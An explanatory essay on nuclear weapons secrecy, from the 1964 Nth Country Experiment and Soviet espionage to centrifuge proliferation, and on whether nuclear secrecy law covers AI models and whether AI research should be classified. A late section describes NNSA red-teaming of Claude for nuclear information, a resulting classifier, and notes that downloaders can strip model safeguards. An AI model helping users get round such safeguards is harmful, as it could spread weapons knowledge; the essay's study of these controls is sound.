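In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether secrecy about bomb design still offered much protection. Four countries had the bomb, and officials worried about an unspecified "Nth country" that might be next. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified sources. The weapon had to be powerful enough that having a few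 would give a small country more influence abroad.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed their doctorates, began work that spring. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that published new documents on the experiment, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They still needed high-level security clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be born secret.

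Dobson and Selden completed their final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A State Department notice described the result as a workable weapon design, and James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told the two men that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The government disclosed that the physicists had succeeded using only unclassified sources. It classified everything else, and much of their report is still secret.

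The three physicists had advantages that limit what the result shows. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and they had two decades of published research. They also noted possible security leaks in the open literature, so some of the information that helped them may have been published by mistake.

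Nobody built the device, either. An appendix to the report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff. Most of the expense was for making plutonium. By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy about basic design added perhaps a few years' work by a very small team in a capable country, but making the plutonium still required an industry.

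### What Soviet spies gained

The Soviet Union had the secret information that Livermore withheld from its physicists. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who had offered to spy at 19, separately supplied the design, which gave Moscow some confidence that it was genuine. Soviet agents collected about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, although fewer than one in a thousand of its workers were spies.

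The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American one. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway judges that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which means spying saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that spying may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists feared disinformation and laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Checking a correct design is usually quicker than inventing one, so spying probably saved some time, but two or three years is only a rough estimate.

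American forecasts can't show whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1949 a US intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The analysts did not know the full extent of the spying, but they may also have underrated Soviet science.

The stolen design also weakened an American and British attempt to control material by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union was left with poorer ore, which would have made it slow and expensive to separate enough U-235 for a bomb. But the ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and the spies had supplied a plutonium bomb design.

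General Groves's wartime security system might have caught more spies if that had been its main purpose. He later testified that it had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. He was also anxious to keep the project's cost from Congress. Army intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) shared responsibility for detecting spies and distrusted each other. The system kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, an ally that had sympathisers among the scientists.

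### Skills that documents leave out

Even a complete set of drawings leaves out some of the knowledge required for a weapons programme. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* calls this tacit knowledge and quotes a definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through practice, the way they learn to ride a bicycle.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to examine how much bomb-making depends on skill that is not written down. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore said that even very large computer programs did not replace human judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability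 to make them. A later programme would have to reinvent some of the work, even if it had the old documents.

Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives a shorter account of the Soviet and British cases. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds evidence from Livermore and Pakistan.

| Programme | Knowledge it started with | What happened |
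|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb | Took four years, slightly longer than the original project |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Took longer than the original project and arrived at a different design |
| Livermore, early 1950s | All of Los Alamos's written knowledge | Its first two tests failed |
| Pakistan, from 1982 | Reportedly, a Chinese design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs | Little apparent gain in speed |

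None of these cases isolates the effect of a lack of skill. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years whatever its designers knew. Livermore is a cleaner comparison because it had American money and materials as well as the documents. But its designers were trying new materials and methods, so inexperience was not the only reason to expect failures. The Pakistani case depends on press reports.

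Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably won't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with these views, because it ended with a design on paper and didn't test whether the participants could build anything.

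Tacit knowledge gives a government some protection that does not depend on classification. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable American weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. Another country could not get that experience by stealing a file, but it might by recruiting someone who has it.

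### How the centrifuge spread

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, did a great deal to spread the modern centrifuge. He had worked on the technology in the Soviet Union after the war with a group of Soviet and German scientists, and the Soviet authorities released him in 1956. In April 1957 he spent two hours in Amsterdam explaining what he knew to Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch enrichment programme. On the next working day the Dutch abandoned their existing design for one like his. American intelligence agents had also found Zippe, and he eventually agreed to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, by Wood, Glaser and Kemp, traces the later American and European machines to that work.

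By 1960 the Dutch could separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges, and the West Germans were making progress. The AEC considered declassifying its own research if it could not persuade them to keep theirs secret. In July an American delegation gave Kistemaker a two-page guide to what he should classify. The Dutch and West German governments agreed, and in March 1961 they classified all their centrifuge work. Kistemaker later called the arrangement ridiculous because he did not believe anyone could keep such developments secret.

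Secrecy failed to stop A. Q. Khan from stealing centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for civilian reactors. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Montgomery argues that the theft slowed the programmes that relied on it.

Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan took. His plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to pursue the stolen one, which it could not make entirely at home. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Iran recognised that its original centrifuge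 was poor, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009.

Buying parts abroad also made the programmes visible. British and American intelligence agencies had infiltrated Khan's network and knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted. Knowledge of the machines also helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant.

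This evidence doesn't fully support Montgomery's claim that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a "nonproliferation success". The two-year average comes from other countries' programmes, and by his own account Pakistan had a weak industrial base, so it might have been late with a simpler machine too. Pakistan still got the bomb, and North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and began making the parts itself. That probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile, although its first test in 2006 used plutonium.

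Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, poses a larger challenge to technology controls, arguing that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He studied about 20 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had developed centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. He thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up.

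Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both accounts, the most successful countries developed their own simple centrifuges, and secrecy about Urenco's designs did little to stop them. Export controls mainly affected governments that lacked the confidence or organisation to do the work at home. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, and he accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

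### What secrecy cost

Secrecy also hindered the officials who were supposed to oversee the weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was responsible for the nuclear programme, was legally entitled to know how many bombs the country had and where they were. George Marshall, the defense secretary, refused to tell it. According to the *Los Angeles Review of Books*' review of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the committee met in May 1951 to discuss asking again and ended up debating how many guards its own vault would need. In the 1980s William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer, worked out the size and locations of the stockpile by reading public documents and looking around.

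The AEC also concealed harm from the people who suffered it. It played down the effects of radiation and nuclear waste, especially on Pacific Islanders and Native Americans in the Southwest. It also suppressed documents about doctors who had injected patients with plutonium to study its effects, without properly explaining this to them. These cases are the most serious charge against the system. The patients needed to know about the injections, and a foreign weapons designer would have learned little from that information.

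Secrecy also damaged careers. The FBI investigated the character and loyalty of everyone who worked at the national laboratories, even those whose own research was open, and of students with certain federal grants. It investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years. Left-wing physicists lost jobs and clearances, and a senior personnel official at Oak Ridge lost his post for "homosexual activity".

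Classification was easier to start than to stop. The US government now spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification for military, diplomatic and nuclear secrets combined. Officials sometimes kept documents classified for reasons unrelated to their contents. In the late 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to delay the release of some papers by six months so that a double agent could pass them to the Soviet Union as real secrets.

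The harm to civilian research is harder to measure. Norway and the Netherlands opened a joint research reactor in 1951, when most reactor designs were still secret in the United States. Its builders had questioned Manhattan Project veterans and traded heavy water for French advice. In 1953 Kistemaker's group enriched a tiny sample of uranium in a machine it had built largely on its own. A physicist in Norway then used Dutch uranium to measure a property that the Americans still classified. American, British and Canadian officials had predicted at a 1948 meeting that any competent adversary would eventually discover a scientific fact for itself, and that continued secrecy would then only hold back the countries practising it and their friends.

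The Dutch and Norwegian work shows that secrecy led to duplicated effort and lost cooperation, but not how much faster reactors would have developed without it. The four American companies that gave up centrifuge research at the AEC's request are a more direct example of lost research.

American officials declassified nuclear technology mostly in response to Soviet progress, although Dutch scientists believed that their own results had forced the decision. Once the Soviet Union had a technology, keeping it secret no longer protected the American lead, so officials were more willing to release it even if a smaller country could use it towards a bomb. This makes secrecy harder to judge, because for much of the 1950s its main purpose was to stay ahead of the Soviet Union rather than to stop weapons from spreading.

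### The openness reforms

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began the Department of Energy's Openness Initiative in 1993. The initiative revealed most of the nuclear programme's past abuses, according to the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. By then, many of the people affected had waited decades for an explanation.

Officials across the government declassified more than 1.1 billion pages within about a decade. They still review some 100 million pages a year, but agencies create new secret documents faster than that. Wellerstein concludes that secrecy controls are slow to disappear and may not work well against the spread of technology. He thinks secrecy makes most sense for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do much more harm than good, and that someone can control. Much of the early reactor science that the United States classified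 failed at least the first of these tests.

### Information compared with material

Control over material did more than control over information to slow countries that wanted the bomb. By the best estimate, the most damaging theft of nuclear secrets sped up a weapons program by two or three years, and the Livermore physicists produced a design without any secrets. A country with a design still had to build reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and which other governments can look for. Both the National Security Archive and the Asterisk essay identify fissile material as the main obstacle, though the Archive thinks that design information still deserves special protection.

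Controls on nuclear materials also failed. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which was shipped from Britain and went into a reactor for Israel's weapons programme. British diplomats chose not to tell the Americans. Israel had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and the agreement gave Norway only a very limited right to check. In the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Under the agency's basic agreements, governments declare which sites inspectors will see. About 140 countries have since accepted stricter inspections, but they did so voluntarily.

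The Soviet use of poor ore showed that knowledge and material also depend on each other. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, a determined state can now make its own fissile material without buying anything that exporters control, in plants that are very hard to detect. He therefore recommends that governments put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead states to want the bomb.

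## Does nuclear secrecy law already cover AI models?

The Atomic Energy Act does not mention AI, but its definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on nuclear weapon design and names no particular source. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Act may therefore already apply to AI models. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be producing Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources.
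2. The developer may then be communicating Restricted Data to the user. That is a crime if the developer has "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States.
3. If nuclear information is embedded in weights that anyone can download, the model itself may be born secret.

They add that the energy secretary or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine suspicious outputs, and that some capable models may already be illegal to release. They rely mainly on the *Progressive* case, in which a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. They cite no case in which a court applied the Act to a computer program's output, so their estimate of a "high chance" of liability is a prediction from one preliminary order.

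### Is a model's answer Restricted Data?

The DOE's classification rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge" in any medium. That includes an answer on a screen, and the definition does not require a human author. The rule also covers the kind of synthesis that models perform, because officials may classify a statement that combines unclassified facts "in a specific way", or a large collection of similar facts because of how someone selected and arranged them.

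Most conversations about nuclear subjects would still be lawful. The DOE presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are classified. Officials may classify new information only if they reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk. They cannot classify it if they have significant doubt about the need.

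Procedure is a bigger obstacle for Zhang and Henderson. The current rule keeps the 1998 requirement that the secretary or deputy secretary of energy sign any decision to treat private work as Restricted Data. It also requires a public notice, which can omit the details. Yet the same rule presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the DOE's director of classification has judged it. That presumption is hard to reconcile with the signature requirement. If the signature requirement prevails as the more specific provision, an original weapon idea from a private company's chatbot is not officially Restricted Data until the secretary or deputy secretary signs.

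A model might also repeat information the DOE classified decades ago, perhaps because a leaked document was in its training data. The government could then argue that the information was already secret and needed no new classification decision. The user would see the same text in both cases.

The signature requirement is part of a classification rule that may expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would end the rule in July 2031 unless the department extended it. This change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. If the rule expired, the Act's broad definition would remain, without the signature requirement that now limits its use against private work.

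### Who communicates it?

The main criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and discloses it to another person. Prosecutors can't charge a program, so they would have to identify a person or company to charge. The developer of a closed model is the obvious candidate, because it controls the servers and the software that deliver the model's answer. The developer has not read the answer, but its own model wrote it, which distinguishes the developer from a telephone company that only carries its customers' words.

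The user is harder to prosecute for receiving an answer, because under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the information is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, neither the developer nor anyone else communicates anything to him when it answers a question. The government would have to treat the earlier release of the weights as the communication, so it matters whether the weights themselves contain Restricted Data.

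### What must the developer know?

The government would have to rely on the "reason to believe" clause against a developer with no wish to harm the country, just as with the press. The clause, which now carries a maximum fine of $50,000, concerns whether "such data will be utilized" to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. "Such data" most naturally means the particular information disclosed, and a developer usually knows nothing about a particular answer until the user already has it.

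Zhang and Henderson apply their reading of the *Progressive* ruling to AI and suggest that proving a model reveals dangerous nuclear concepts might be nearly enough by itself to meet this requirement. They think a developer's published safety warnings would strengthen the government's case. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that the industry was "substantially closer" to real risks in fields including nuclear weapons.

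A general warning is weaker evidence than they suggest. It shows that a company knew future models might be dangerous, but not that it expected a particular answer to reach someone who would use it against the United States. The company could also point to the tests and filters it adopted because of the danger. It would be much stronger evidence if the model had produced a usable weapon design in an internal test and the company had then released it without a fix. If courts did treat general warnings as evidence against developers, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them, and the public would learn less about the risks.

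Zhang and Henderson do not discuss the lesser offence for government contractors, which applies whatever the motive. Under the current U.S. Code, the contractor must know or have reason to believe that the data is restricted, and the maximum fine is $12,500. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that major AI companies were starting to sell their models to the government, which could make the companies contractors. The statute does not limit the offence to data learned through a contract. But the contractor must communicate the data "knowingly", and a company may not do so when its software answers a stranger automatically.

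### Can weights be born secret?

Whether a model's weights hold information in the legal sense is disputed. ICLE's *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026), a brief about personal data, argues that language models do not store records as a database does. Their weights encode the probabilities of text sequences, and ICLE concludes that the privacy risk arises mainly when a model produces output. On that view, officials should focus on a model's outputs.

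But models do memorise some text. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* describes research in which fine-tuning a model on one author's work brought out memorised passages by more than 30 unrelated authors. A model may therefore hold text that ordinary questions do not reveal, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try to extract it by further training. The DOE's rule defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A model file from which users can reliably extract such information fits that definition fairly well.

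Zhang and Henderson think that a model might not be born secret if its developer can stop it from communicating nuclear secrets. In that case, only the outputs would be secret. The developer of a closed model can block those outputs with a filter, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

That practical difference does not determine whether the weights are secret, just as a document is equally secret in a safe or on a desk. If a model's weights contain Restricted Data, filtering the model's answers does not remove it, and a closed developer's engineers would need security clearances to handle the file. The filter does affect what a developer communicates to the public, since a closed developer communicates only the answers that get through, whereas an open-weight developer communicates the whole file.

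Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. Officials would struggle to apply that idea. They can black out a paragraph in a report, but if a model's weights don't store each fact separately, there may be nothing comparable to remove.

The classification rule could also affect open releases, because anyone who holds matter that potentially contains Restricted Data must have the DOE review it before publishing it. Applied literally to weights, this would require government review before release without any new law. But the rule's detailed instructions concern page markings, cover sheets and portions of documents, so a developer could reasonably argue that the DOE never designed it for models.

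### Three public facts and one restricted idea

Suppose a student asks a commercial chatbot a difficult physics question, and the model combines three public facts into an idea about weapon design. No public source contains the idea, and the DOE's classification guides list it as secret.

*The user.* The student was curious and did not intend to harm the country or help another, so receiving the answer is not a crime. Someone asking on behalf of a foreign weapons programme could commit an offence even if the model refused to answer, because the Act also punishes attempts. If the student posts the answer online, he is communicating it, and prosecutors would need to show that he had reason to believe someone would put it to harmful use. His defence is good if he did not realise what the idea was, and weaker if officials had warned him.

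The developer's system gave a user the restricted idea, but the developer did not know that the model could produce it, so a conviction for that first answer seems unlikely. If the DOE then warns the developer and it leaves the model unchanged, prosecutors have a much stronger case the next time a user gets the same answer. The government could also ask a court to order the developer to block the answer. Its request would be stronger if the energy secretary had first declared the idea Restricted Data in writing.

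If the model learned only the three public facts, its weights resemble a shelf of textbooks, and the restricted idea did not exist until the model combined them. But if the model gives the same answer to almost anyone who asks an obvious question, the weights arguably "reveal" the idea, even if it wasn't in the training data. If the user has to guide the model through twenty carefully chosen questions, the user has done much of the work. The classification rule sets no threshold between these cases. A model that looks up the facts on the internet is an even harder case, and Zhang and Henderson ask the government to say when such research becomes secret.

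### What happens to state AI laws

Under a doctrine called field preemption, federal law displaces state law, even where the two do not conflict, if Congress has left the states no room to regulate a subject. The 1954 Act placed civilian nuclear development under a central federal authority (de La Bruyère, 2025). Zhang and Henderson add that the Act has no savings clause, which would expressly preserve state laws. They conclude that the federal government may already have exclusive power over the risks of nuclear information.

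SB-1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made AI developers liable for certain disasters, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company could have argued that the nuclear part duplicated the federal ban on communicating Restricted Data.

That argument would leave much of such a law intact. The Atomic Energy Act does not regulate information about nerve agents or viruses. Paying victims after an attack is also different from deciding what a model may say, and in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant even though the federal government regulated the plant's safety. A state that required developers to test for dangerous nuclear answers would face a more serious challenge, because it would have to decide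 which answers were dangerous.

### Checking an answer without a clearance

A developer cannot easily find out whether its model reveals nuclear secrets. Its staff can judge whether an answer sounds plausible, but without security clearances they cannot compare it with classified designs. They also cannot informally ask someone with a clearance, because the DOE forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in the open literature. Even a comment could tell an adversary that a guess was right. Similarly, if a filter made a model refuse exactly the questions with secret answers, a patient user could learn from the refusals what was secret.

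Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE's weapons agency. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* does not report what the staff got Claude to produce.

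After a year of these tests, the two organisations built a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. They developed it in four stages:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
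3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. This let it test the classifier without giving the government its users' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked the resulting labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 benign ones in a set of 300. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of benign prompts would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

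Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, but another system classed these as harmless after reviewing flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. All these results come from Anthropic, although the NNSA checked the labels in the artificial test.

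The classifier does not settle the legal question, because it is designed to detect signs of weapons work rather than Restricted Data. It may flag a conversation that contains nothing secret, or pass an innocent-looking one that contains a classified fact not on the list. Zhang and Henderson also worry that private arrangements with the government may work for a few large companies but leave smaller ones with no clear way to get their models checked. They want the DOE to publish thresholds and guidance.

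President Biden had tried to make this testing routine. His October 2024 national security memorandum on AI told the DOE to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, including through classified tests that used Restricted Data. It is unclear whether the memorandum still guides the agencies.

A related group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, was founded in 2024 and survived the change of administration. It brings together experts from several departments, including the Department of Energy (DOE). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce was still expanding in May 2026 under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. The DOE included nuclear and radiological security in the taskforce's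 original remit. But when the government announced new pre-release tests of models in 2026, it named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The proposed ATOMIC Act would add tests for nuclear information.

The AI industry has meanwhile turned to a problem it can study without secret data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts found it hard to assess weapons risks without nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. They recommended studying the security of nuclear sites and materials instead, including whether AI could help someone steal material for a bomb. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on stopping people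 from acting on it.

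## Should AI research be classified as nuclear research was?

The Atomic Energy Act applies to an AI model only when nuclear information is involved. Some researchers propose going further, with a law that would make certain AI research secret whatever the resulting model is for. They are mainly concerned with algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models. A more efficient training method lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, so publishing it could help a rival state or a criminal group.

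*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a scheme in which Congress would authorise agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. It calls the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for such a law. Anyone who published classified research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information, but researchers could release their findings once officials had declassified them. The scheme also includes government approval for the release of models. The paper compares chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science.

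Their evidence that nuclear secrecy worked is thin. They note that only nine states have the bomb and that there are no well-known reports of a non-state group having one, and suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. But security guarantees, treaties and the cost of fissile material could also explain this. They also repeat Quist's account of the withheld graphite measurement, which Park and colleagues had already cast doubt on. The Act is more useful as a model for drafting such a law than as evidence of what the law would achieve.

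### Why chip controls might not be enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence for now. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission.

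Better algorithms would weaken those limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train the same system without asking permission. A single discovery can also bring more than a year's progress at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

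The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". An earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), suggests more tentatively that limits on algorithmic progress may be necessary, depending on how capable AI has become. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

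A ban on research goes further than the nuclear law, which restricts sharing Restricted Data but not producing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check or support such a ban, only a few of which involve secrecy. One is government review of papers before publication, for which Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. Another is to stop existing algorithms from spreading, with the born-secret rule as the precedent. He thinks this would delay a covert project at first but give no continuing assurance that the project had not advanced.

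### Preventing a catastrophe or keeping a lead

Mark and Scher offer two reasons for classification: it could keep dangerous methods from people who would misuse them and valuable ones from America's rivals. These aims require different rules when an American laboratory discovers a powerful training method. A government that wants to keep a lead would have the laboratory hide the method and use it. But if it fears that the resulting model will escape control, hiding the method does not help, because the laboratory can still build the model. Secrecy alone serves both aims only when the danger comes from outsiders.

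The aims also conflict over what to tell foreign governments. Scher and colleagues would allow international inspections, and they accept that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A government guarding that lead would want to keep those inspectors out of its laboratories.

Worries about theft by a rival state need not lead to classification. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported that Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, also considered OpenAI a tempting target for Chinese espionage. A company can respond by improving its security and publishing less without any new law. Classification would add criminal penalties and probably security clearances for engineers.

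### Andreessen's account of a meeting with officials

Four months later, Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had threatened to classify parts of the mathematics behind AI. He said this on a July 2024 podcast in which he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump. They said they had warned the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might mean banning kinds of mathematics. By Andreessen's account, officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and "that research vanished", and that it could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

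Andreessen called this a verbatim quotation, but Fortune's report (2024) named no official and included no White House response. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the investors as saying they had met the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary. That does not show which of them, if any, made the remark.

In December, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that meetings in May 2024 had been "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman disputed his description of the administration's meetings with AI companies. But Altman was responding to the claim that officials wanted to work with two or three companies and shut out the rest, and his reply did not address the remark about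 mathematics. In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded "True" to a video of Andreessen's comments. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site that welcomed the response, does not report that Sacks attended the meetings.

The story therefore rests on Andreessen's word, and he told it while campaigning against the administration's AI policy. The remark he reports is also historically inaccurate. Government laboratories continued to work on nuclear physics after it was classified, and the AEC lifted its restrictions on mathematics in 1948. Officials also could not have carried out the threat by themselves. Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify AI research and conclude that Congress would have to grant it.

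### Code, weights and the First Amendment

If Congress passed such a law, how courts ruled on it would depend partly on whether the First Amendment protects the material it restricts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher rely on lower-court rulings, beginning with one in a 1990s dispute over encryption.

The plaintiff in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* was an academic who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and described it in a paper. Arms-export rules required a licence for such software, and he argued that they stopped him from teaching his method or presenting it at conferences. A district court agreed in 1996 that the software was speech. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which issued an opinion in 1999. Mark and Scher read that opinion as not extending protection to object code, the version of a program that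 instructs a machine rather than a reader. They also stress that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court likewise distinguished what code expresses from what it does. Courts have often upheld rules aimed at what code does. In 2008 a district court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite his argument that code is speech.

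Mark and Scher apply these rulings to the parts of AI development:

| What the government might restrict | Is it protected? | Mark and Scher's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Yes in universities; probably in companies, perhaps less strongly | Courts have long protected academic freedom |
| Training and inference algorithms | Probably | People write them in readable text, discuss them and teach them |
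| Model weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine, and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one |
| A model's outputs | Probably, as the speech of the person using the model | The user means to communicate something, even if the model distorts it |

The conclusion about weights is the most open to challenge. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to express things, which makes function and expression harder to separate than in an encryption program. A university group that publishes weights for others to study could also claim to be communicating its research, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle.

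If Mark and Scher are right, classification would restrict the part of AI with the strongest First Amendment protection. Classification alone would not be a prior restraint, since the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers obtained them. The constitutional problem arises when the government enforces classification by forbidding publication. It would then have to meet Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

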